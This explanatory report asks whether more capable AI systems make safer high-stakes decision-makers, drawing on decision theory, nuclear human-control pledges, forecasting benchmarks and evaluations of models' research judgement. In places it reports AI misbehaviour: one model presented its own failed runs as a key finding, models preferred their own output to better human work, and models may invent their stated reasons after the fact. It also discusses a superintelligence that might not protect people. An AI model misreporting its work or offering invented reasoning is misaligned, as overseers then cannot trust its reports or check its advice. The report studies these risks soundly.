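# Does greater capability make powerful AI decision-makers less prone to catastrophic choices?

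## The claim and what it depends on

Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems to become safer holders of power as they become more capable. They reason that many of the disasters leaders have caused were also disasters for the leaders themselves, who started wars they went on to lose, ignored accurate warnings, or stuck with plans that were visibly failing. Someone with more foresight would have seen the ruin coming and acted differently to avoid it. So the more intelligent the system that makes a decision or advises the person making it, the fewer catastrophes there should be.

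Versions of this idea are common in writing on defence. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the usual argument that AI could process more information than people can, decide much faster, and perhaps make fewer choices out of emotion. The brief also warns against handing such decisions over to AI. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports a similar hope in a 2018 study from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The study argued that better reconnaissance helps when nuclear powers mistrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions, because it gives leaders more credible information.

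In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that the greatest strategic catastrophes come less from pure irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will unfold. Keay expects AI to help by mapping far more of the paths a crisis could take than a human staff could examine, but rejects both the idea of an AI oracle that outthinks human leaders and the idea that AI will rush everyone into catastrophe. If Keay is right about the cause, past leaders lacked a better model of the war, and the claim that more capable AI is less prone to catastrophic choices looks strong.

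People who reject the claim can accept nearly all of this and dispute only the last step, that foreseeing a disaster leads the decision-maker to avoid it. Foresight prevents a catastrophe only if the decision-maker wants to avoid it, acts on what it foresees every time, and still has a better option after its rivals have acted.

### The terms

The AI systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write code and draft plans. An AI agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to use them. It takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes the task. The Stanford HAI brief describes such agents as models that "can reason about uncertainty and decide what actions are optimal", which seems to assume an answer to the question this report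 examines. A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

Capability means how well a system performs cognitive tasks such as prediction, planning and persuasion, whatever goals it serves, so a swindler and an honest accountant may be equally capable. Judgement is narrower. It means forming accurate beliefs about a situation and choosing the action that, given those beliefs, best serves one's goals. Goals are the outcomes that a system's choices steadily push towards. The word is a convenient shorthand when applied to machines, and some researchers avoid it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested how eight language models answer questions of nuclear policy, refers only to "tendencies" in the models' outputs, to avoid implying that models hold views. Alignment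 is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, or the people it affects, intend.

A catastrophic choice is a decision that causes, or knowingly risks, mass death or irreversible loss of control over the future. A leader who knowingly risks nuclear war has made a catastrophic choice even if no war follows. An AI decision-maker is any AI system in a role with large consequences whose choices take effect or whose advice people follow in practice. A human signature alone does not exclude a system from this definition.

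### Four routes to a catastrophic choice

The simplest route to a catastrophic choice is misjudgement, as when a man drives his truck onto a frozen lake because he wrongly thinks the ice will hold. Another is unreliability, as when a pharmacist who knows the job and has filled ten thousand prescriptions correctly swaps two bottles one afternoon. Bad goals can cause harm without any error. A roofer on commission, for example, sees that a roof is sound and sells the owner a new one anyway. Rivalry can cause harm even when everyone is competent and decent. Each captain in a fishing fleet may know that the stock is collapsing and still keep fishing, because other boats will catch any fish left behind.

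Elementary decision theory shows where each of these enters. To weigh an action *a*, list its possible outcomes *o*, multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, and add up the results:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

EV stands for expected value. The probabilities P are the decision-maker's beliefs and the values V are its goals. A consistent decision-maker takes the action with the highest EV.

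Suppose a government is considering seizing a disputed island (the numbers are invented). Success is worth 10 points, a war is worth −1,000, and leaving the island alone is worth 0. If the government puts the chance of war at one in a thousand, it calculates the expected value of seizing the island as 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about +9, so it goes ahead. If the true chance is one in twenty, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40.5. A better forecaster would have found the true chance and left the island alone. Believers in the claim have this kind of case in mind, and they are right about it.

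Even if the government knows the true odds from the start, it may still invade, for any of three reasons. First, it may count a war as a loss of only 100, because other people will die in it. The total for invading is then 9.5 − 5, or +4.5. Second, it may value the war properly but face a rival that will take the island and threaten the mainland unless the government moves first. Leaving the island alone may then be worth −60, which makes invading, at −40.5, the better choice. (Whether clever rivals could strike a deal instead is a separate question.) Third, even with good values and no such rival, the system that makes the choice may depart from its own best answer one time in a hundred. Over enough crises, it will invade when its own best answer is not to.

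More capability may well make mistakes rarer. But it also makes a system with bad goals better at achieving them, and a long record of good performance gives people a reason to stop checking, so the rare mistake goes uncaught. Whether goals tend to improve as intelligence grows is disputed; on one well-known view, the two are independent. When decision-makers compete, better forecasts can even hasten a catastrophe, as when a fishing captain learns that the fish will be gone by spring and so has more reason to catch them now.

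### Three comparisons

Strictly, the claim compares a stronger AI with a weaker AI in the same job, but arguments about it often shift between this and two other comparisons without anyone noticing. The claim is hard to test because when a developer replaces an old model with a new one, the two usually differ in training data and safety training as well as in capability. A change in behaviour between them therefore does not show the effect of capability.

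Comparing an AI with a human leader is different from comparing it with a less capable AI, and the Stanford HAI brief's points about speed and emotion concern the first comparison. Factors other than capability affect human leaders' decisions. Leaders answer to voters and courts, may have family in the capital, and could die in a war they start. They can also be vain or exhausted. A new model could therefore make better decisions than last year's model but worse ones than a cautious prime minister, or better decisions than a reckless prime minister without improving on last year's model.

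The claim also depends on how AIs dealing with one another compare with humans doing the same. Leaders of different states differ in temperament and training, so when one misreads a crisis, another may not. If several governments take advice from the same few models, they could all misread it in the same way at the same time. Fast systems might also exchange threats before anyone has time to reconsider, or they might find terms that tired diplomats would have missed. Testing a single adviser, however thoroughly, cannot show which would happen.

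### What AI decides now

AI is now ordinary equipment in the US armed forces. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The Maven Smart System, an AI platform the military uses to analyse data, is smaller but closer to operations. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems.

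User counts are weak evidence of AI's role in decisions, because an officer who uses it to tidy up a memo counts the same as one who uses it to plan a strike. More relevant evidence comes from the security journal War on the Rocks, which reports that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Diplomacy is also moving towards using AI. Jensen and colleagues cite the US State Department's AI strategy of September 2025 alongside the military programmes.

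For years, companies have let software set prices, schedule shifts and approve loans, mostly with programs much simpler than a language model. More recently, language models have begun drafting plans that managers then sign. This is harder for outsiders to detect, because the signature looks the same whether the manager rewrote the plan or never read it.

Diella, the best-known AI system in public office, has not been shown to have made any decisions. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on Albania's online portal for government services. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". A week later its avatar appeared on a screen in parliament with a speech arguing that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

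Five months on, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as still a chatbot. (The court case concerns the actor Anila Bisha, who says that the government used her face and voice without her consent.) An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told Shehu that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker behind the avatar. In August, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) still reported only that Diella would "eventually" help to evaluate tenders. Prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, though not the tenders for Diella itself.

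In the latest step, on 17 November 2026, Diella presented a new model of centralised state purchasing. Kalemi (2026) covered the presentation for the public broadcaster in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama's speech, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, shows how early the project was. The government was ready to start building the new electronic system, Diella was being prepared for a role in every stage of it, and humans would still make the decisions.

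A cabinet title is neither sufficient nor necessary for an AI to be a decision-maker. A program that ranks threats for a headquarters becomes one when the staff stop questioning its rankings. The staff are then practicing deference, which means letting AI systems make decisions that humans no longer check in substance.

### The nuclear promises

The clearest limit governments have set on AI decision-making concerns nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. Israel and North Korea are the other two nuclear-armed states. The wording varies a good deal across the statements in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

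The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, when they jointly committed to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The United States repeated the substance of that promise in May 2026. Britain had already said in June 2022 that human political control would continue regardless of any AI in its strategic systems. Pakistan supports the general principle and has endorsed a 2024 summit text with nearly the same wording as the 2022 promise.

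Other countries have made weaker or vaguer commitments. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role, but opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argues, the phrase has no clear legal definition. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping joined President Joe Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, a Chinese white paper referred only to control over "all relevant weapons systems", which Saalman reads as a return to looser wording. Saalman also points out that the United States asks for "human control" in nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" in conventional ones, which leaves some doubt about which standard applies to weapons that can carry either kind of warhead.

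According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers share no definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations and are holding no active talks on how to enforce the principle. The principle is usually described as keeping a human "in the loop". Under a definition that the Pentagon adopted in 2012, this means that a weapon can engage only targets that a human operator has selected and authorised. (A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but need not approve anything.) That definition covers the firing of a weapon, but not whether a person or an AI wrote the assessment that persuaded someone to fire.

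This gap matters most for the claim. Jensen and colleagues stress that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach leaders. A promise about the final decision alone would hold even if an AI had written all of the president's briefing material. The 2022 wording is better because it also covers "informing", although a person who merely forwards the material could claim to have been involved.

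The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends that leaders, at a minimum, know when an assessment came from an AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. None of the seven governments' statements on the Arms Control Association's list goes that far. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles would have the authority to disregard an AI's assessment, but quite possibly not enough time to do so.

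## How greater capability can improve high-stakes judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, that the satellite system was too new to trust, and that ground radar showed no missiles. He was right. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, and thought that colleagues with purely military training would have passed the warning on.

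The warning system that Petrov overruled only detected flashes and did not reason about them. Petrov weighed its alarming report against everything else he knew, which is what people who expect greater capability to prevent catastrophic choices hope a more capable AI would do. People often cite his case as a reason to keep humans in charge, since he correctly judged the alarm to be false. But if he was right that his colleagues would have reported an attack, the outcome depended partly on who had the night shift, and a system that reasoned as he did on every shift would be an improvement.

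### Human leaders as the baseline

Most leaders in a crisis have done worse than Petrov at reading the evidence. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the usual errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders fit new information to what they already believe. They overestimate how united a rival government is and how carefully it plans its actions. They also assume the rival knows their intentions are peaceful, so they take its defensive preparations as proof of hostility. Errors like these can lead to a war that neither side wanted.

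Jervis thought some of this attachment to old beliefs was reasonable. Someone who dropped a well-supported belief at the first contrary report would be wrong more often than someone who held on to it, and scientists hold on to good theories for the same reason. Good judgement requires knowing how much weight an old belief deserves, and a more capable system could plausibly be better at this.

Leaders also make decisions when they are exhausted or frightened. Software does not tire, and a model can assess its ten-thousandth alert as carefully as its first. Weak models have this advantage over human staff as much as strong ones do. Greater capability can help prevent misread signals, though, because telling a real attack from a cloud takes judgement.

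### What free information is worth

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the theoretical case its firmest piece in 1967. He proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a single rational decision-maker. (Expected utility is another name for expected value.)

Suppose a government hears that a neighbour is about to bomb its airfields, and puts the chance that the warning is true at 40%. (The numbers are again invented.) Striking first has a value of −30 whether or not the warning is true, because it saves the airfields but starts a war. Waiting has a value of −100 if the attack comes and 0 if it does not, which averages to −40. The government therefore strikes, even though there is a 60% chance that the warning is false and the war is needless.

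Now let the government consult a second sensor first, without cost or delay. The sensor gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not an attack is coming. If it reports an attack, the chance of a real one rises to 86% and the government strikes. If it reports no attack, the chance falls to 7% and the government waits, at an average cost of 6.9. The sensor will report an attack 42% of the time, so the plan as a whole is worth 0.42 × (−30) + 0.58 × (−6.9), or −16.6. Other sensors would give other results:

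| Second sensor | Best plan | Expected value | Chance of a needless strike | Chance of being bombed while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strike | −30 | 60% | 0% |
| Right 55% of the time | Strike whatever the sensor reports | −30 | 60% | 0% |
| Right 90% of the time | Strike only if the sensor reports an attack | −16.6 | 6% | 4% |
| Always right | Strike only if the sensor reports an attack | −12 | 0% | 0% |

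The 55% sensor is too poor to change the decision, so it is worthless, but it does no harm because the government can ignore it. This is the whole idea of the proof, which Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out in a few lines. Write *e* for each report the agent might receive and EV(*a* | *e*) for the value of action *a* once that report is in:

Deciding now = max over *a* of [ Σ P(*e*) × EV(*a* | *e*) ]

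Looking first = Σ P(*e*) × [ max over *a* of EV(*a* | *e*) ]

An agent that decides now has to pick one action to cover every possible report. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each. The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima, so looking first is at least as good. It is strictly better, as Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out, if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. (Skyrms also traces the idea back to two unpublished pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.)

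Good's theorem guarantees a better result on average, but not fewer of any particular disaster. The last column of the table shows how often the worst outcome in the example occurs, in which the neighbour bombs a government that is waiting. Without a sensor this never happens, because the government always strikes. With the 90% sensor it happens 4% of the time. Better information can therefore lead a perfectly rational agent to run a risk that it used to avoid.

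The proof also assumes, among other things, that looking does not change what the agent is looking at. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. A similar problem arises when other people respond to the agent. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in strategic settings where actions alter the probabilities of the states they depend on, so information can hurt an agent that has rivals.

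The agent must also draw the right conclusion from what it learns, act on it, and know beforehand that it will do both. Skyrms imagines two people who fail these conditions. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows. The other is a compulsive loser who understands the evidence and then picks the worst option. The leaders Jervis described are more ordinary examples. If a leader interprets every report to fit an old belief, more reports may only make the leader surer of a mistake.

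The value in the theorem is value to the agent, so a better sensor would also help a government bent on conquest.

Schwarz thinks the theorem, as usually stated, is false even for an agent that updates and chooses soundly. For example, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may reasonably refuse a free summary of the novel's plot, because knowing the villain would spoil the book. His other counterexamples involve a predictor who has already guessed whether the agent will look at the information. These cases don't apply to the government with its second sensor, which loses nothing by knowing whether the bombers are coming.

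A larger problem is that the theorem concerns information, while a more capable system may receive exactly the same reports as a weaker one and do more with them. Skyrms resolves much of this problem by showing that the theorem still holds when the agent only thinks and makes no new observation, provided that it has good reason to trust its own thinking. Formally, its present probability for any event must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to end up with. Skyrms also reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers evidence too unclear to make anything certain, which describes most military intelligence. So an hour of free and sound thinking cannot lower the expected value of a decision either, and a more capable system should get more out of that hour.

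### More options and longer horizons

Better planning can help even when the forecast stays the same. Suppose someone on the government's staff notices that the aircraft could scatter to civilian airports. Scattering them loses 5 points but cuts the loss from an attack from 100 to 20, so it is worth 0.4 × (−25) + 0.6 × (−5), or −13. That is better than striking, and better even than the plan with the 90% sensor, so the government avoids a needless war without knowing any more about its neighbour.

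Finding more options helps a decision-maker most when it also gets better at judging them. An ideal decision-maker is never worse off with more options, because it can still choose what it would have chosen without them. A real one has to estimate how good each option is, and the option that looks best out of a hundred is often one it has overrated.

An agent with long-range goals has a strong reason to avoid anything that would end its chances of achieving them. Suppose a cautious policy gains 1 point a year and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that ends everything, while a bold policy gains 1.5 points a year with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. The cautious policy lasts 1,000 years on average and gains about 1,000 points, while the bold one lasts 100 years and gains about 150. An agent that cares only about the next four years would choose the bold policy, because it gains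 nearly 6 points in that time, compared with about 4 for the cautious one.

The argument gives a far-sighted agent a reason to be careful, and greater capability helps it see which policies carry a small yearly risk of disaster. But this reason applies only if the agent cares about the distant future and the disaster would ruin its own plans. An agent that could still pursue its plans after a catastrophe for everyone else would not have this reason to prevent one.

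In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in almost every field, could remove many other threats to human survival, for example by deflecting asteroids and stopping pandemics. If it arrived before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, it could also manage their arrival, so humanity would face one perilous transition instead of several.

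The total risk from some of these threats grows the longer they remain. If they carried a combined 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year (a made-up figure), the risk over fifty years would be about 5%. A superintelligence that arrived fifty years sooner and removed them all would avoid that risk, which would be worthwhile unless the haste made the superintelligence more than 5 percentage points riskier. Bostrom's argument also depends on the superintelligence wanting to protect people, and much of the same book explains why it might not.

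### Forecasting against human experts

None of this shows that more capable models have better judgement. Forecasting is the easiest part of judgement to test, because everyone can eventually see who was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of events that have not happened yet. The answers therefore cannot have leaked into the training data, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The test uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The test compares AI systems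 with "superforecasters", people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that the best model it tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). That is roughly the difference between always giving the actual outcome a 68% chance and always giving it 72%. A year before that paper appeared, members of the public had beaten every language model. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the remaining gap at 0.017 and projected that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

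In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the prediction-market questions. The institute gives these questions more weight because they often concern one-off events, for which it isn't enough to look up how often something usually happens.

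Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, has a commercial interest in the result, but its complaint is fair. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. The institute says this estimate grows less reliable with time. A test can also fail to find a difference that exists.

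Competitions between AI systems and people working on the same questions avoid the problem of an old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on one held by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin so small that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20.03 points. Four of them still beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they are now close. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

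The rise is steep, though some of it comes from engineering around the models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results and combines the forecasts of several models. This matters for the claim that greater capability improves judgement, because the same model can forecast better or worse depending on what its users build around it, though it hardly matters to a government that just wants good forecasts. Most of the questions also resolve fairly soon, which gives developers plenty of results to learn from, whereas nobody has a comparable record of nuclear crises.

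### Choosing experiments

Judgement involves choosing what to do as well as forecasting. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose when each attempt is expensive. It used eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments, so differences in coding skill have little effect on the score.

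Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard. A model's main score is the computing time the expert needs to reach a certain result divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2.

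Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 0.07. The scores of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period without speeding up. So most of the recent acceleration is in how quickly models find a good answer. That speed still matters in a crisis, when a good answer can arrive too late to help.

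In these comparisons, too, the models differ in training as well as in capability. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran an experiment that comes closer to changing capability alone. They had one model, Claude Opus 5.0, do different amounts of thinking, and its score rose with the amount. In the most demanding version, it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the current experiment had finished. It was then 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum setting, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last gain may be due to chance. With the extra thinking, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the results that would make it stop, two steps that war planners have often neglected.

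The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the results varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. A general who wins one battle by luck and concludes that the plan is sound makes the same mistake with more serious consequences.

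Scores also fell when Jaffe and Sherburn stopped telling the models how their work would be marked. On four of the problems, Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 dropped from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems, but both are consistent with a common suspicion that models judge less well when answers are hard to check.

### Leadership and intelligence

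Sceptics doubt that intelligence improves decisions this much, because the most intelligent people are mostly not in charge. They say an AI's main advantage over a person is that it can process a great deal of information quickly, and that IQ scores measure something similar in humans. If that ability were the key to leadership, presidents and chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They do not, so intelligence may matter less to leadership than people who do intellectual work like to think.

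The inference is weaker than it looks, because leaders can fall short of genius even when extra intelligence always improves their chances of being chosen. Suppose a country picks its leader from a million people by adding up their scores on four traits: intelligence, charisma, ambition and luck. The traits count equally, are unrelated to one another and follow a bell curve. The winner will typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, which is roughly the top 1% and well short of the top 0.1%. An extra point of intelligence always helps a candidate as much as an extra point of charisma, and the winner falls short of genius only because hardly anyone is exceptional in all four traits at once.

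The human record also covers a narrow range of capability, so it is a poor guide to systems far outside that range. Even if brilliant presidents made only slightly better decisions than clever ones, that would be weak evidence, either way, about how well a system would decide if it could read every cable from every embassy and work through thousands of possible responses in a few hours.

The sceptics' evidence about who gains power also does not directly address the claim, which is about what people do with power once they have it. An AI adviser does not have to win an election or charm a board of directors, because somebody else installs it. It would be more useful to compare people who already hold office and see whether the more intelligent ones cause fewer disasters.

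The objection still has some force, because much of a leader's work is persuading other people to cooperate. An AI that assesses a crisis correctly can prevent a war only if someone with authority believes it in time.

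## Judgement where mistakes are rare and feedback is poor

A computer can score a model's attempt at a programming task within seconds by running the program against a set of tests. In reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in AI, the developer lets a model make many thousands of attempts and adjusts it to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A bad program does no harm, because the developer deletes it and the model tries again.

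A company decides only once whether to launch an AI more powerful than any before it. If the new system has a flaw that shows only when the system holds real power, the company may learn of it years later, when it can no longer switch the system off. Even if all goes well, nobody will find out whether waiting another year would have been wiser. Decisions to go to war are similar. Leaders make few of them and cannot take them back, and historians argue for decades about whether they were right. Strategic competence means good judgement on large, long-range questions like these, where outcomes are slow, rare or hard to check.

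When disasters are rare, training on results can even teach the wrong lesson. In the earlier island dispute, seizing the island gained 10 points without a war and lost 1,000 with one, so it was a bad choice given the true one-in-twenty chance of war. A government that seized the island in each of twenty such disputes would still have a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of never starting a war. It would then have 200 points, while a government that left every island alone would have 0, and training a model on that record would teach it to seize islands. Ten thousand seizures would lead to about 500 wars, enough to show that seizing islands is a bad choice, but there have never been ten thousand comparable disputes. A simulation could supply them, but the model would then learn whatever odds of war the simulation's designer had assumed.

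Developers can also ask experts to mark a model's answers, but experts disagree on questions of strategy, and more marking does not settle who is right. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, warns that a model trained this way may approximate human judgement, including its errors. It also argues that the market is unlikely to solve the problem, because companies have little short-term reason to build good judgement in areas where feedback is very poor. They may find it easier to keep raising scores on tasks that are easy to check and rely on the skill carrying over.

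Some of it probably carries over, since a model that can find a flaw in a long proof can presumably find one in a war plan. There is a little evidence on how much carries over.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

*Slay the Spire* is a strategy video game that a player can lose and restart as often as necessary. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. The same issue describes a test of whether models could do the jobs of Epoch's staff. Six models tried eleven realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Epoch's answer was "not yet".

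In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked each piece of work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top with 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples.

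A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows the difference. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A headquarters would make the equivalent mistake if it set up a listening post badly, heard nothing, and reported that the enemy had gone quiet.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Relying on a first attempt does little harm in programming, where a failed test prompts the model to try again. In strategy there is no such signal,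 so a model has to look for its own mistakes, and it will not look very hard if it overrates its own work.

Failing every task is less bad than it sounds, because the test leans towards tasks that models still fail. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try. The best average score also rose quickly, from 65% in October to about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that systems with similar benchmark results can still differ a good deal on work that a computer cannot mark.

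Models do even worse when they have to supply the main idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which models had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. By contrast, Opus 5.5 was more efficient than human experts in TasteVal, where the problems were already laid out. Still, 15% may not be a bad result, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and another group of people with the same problem might not have thought of this one either.

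The remaining weaknesses are also getting harder to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick writes that these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A leader who took strategic advice from such a model would have trouble knowing which parts of the advice to doubt.

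### Wisdom as thinking about one's own thinking

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, think that AI lacks wisdom, by which they mean a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve. In such problems, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes or put a non-arbitrary probability on them, the values at stake may not fit on a single scale, or the situation may be far outside anyone's experience. A nuclear crisis has all three features. The expected-value formula is not much help with such problems, because nobody knows what numbers to put in it.

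People get through such problems with rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and with stories about how events might unfold. But rules of thumb conflict, and a story that explained the last crisis may not fit the current one. So a wise person also needs metacognition, the monitoring and directing of one's own thinking. According to Johnson and colleagues, people use it to find missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense before acting on it.

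Petrov did all of this in the few minutes he had to judge the satellite alarm. In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra failed to check that its result made sense. More than a fifth of the runs returned nothing, which should have led it to check its own settings.

Johnson and colleagues were writing about earlier models. They said these models often made up an answer when they should have admitted they didn't know, and misjudged both their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They expect better metacognition to make AI safer. A system whose confidence matched its accuracy could concentrate on the most likely risks, and one that knew its own weaknesses could anticipate where it would fail.

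Others doubt that this is anything more than good reasoning. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, a 2024 essay competition entry, objects to the organisers' definition of wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, because it brings to mind generals and logistics experts working methodically through a problem. The essay would reserve the word for intuition, and compares wisdom to the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that quickly proposes promising moves before a slower search examines where they lead. The essay was not a reply to Johnson and colleagues, but its objection applies to them too, because admitting ignorance and checking one's answer are part of any competent reasoning.

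If wisdom is part of capability, it should improve as models do, which would support the claim that more capable AI is safer. But it may improve more slowly than other abilities. A habit can be essential to good reasoning and still get little training because it rarely changes the score a model is trained on.

The essay also concludes that early advanced AIs should reason in careful steps that people can check, like the philosopher Peter Singer, rather than hand down insights that people must take on trust, like the Dalai Lama. This advice is especially sensible for strategy, because a president's staff cannot wait twenty years to see whether a recommendation was sound, but they can look for a false premise in the argument for it. That check assumes the stated argument is the real one, though, and both works warn that an AI may invent its reasons after the fact.

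### AIs that advise against building better AIs

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a post from early 2026, is mainly about whether to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design better AIs, which then design better ones still. The post suggests that AIs with enough strategic competence might realise that this process is too dangerous because they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage it. They could then persuade people to pause it and help them arrange the pause. Someone who trusted AIs of roughly human ability, but feared what would come after them, might therefore try to make those AIs better strategists.

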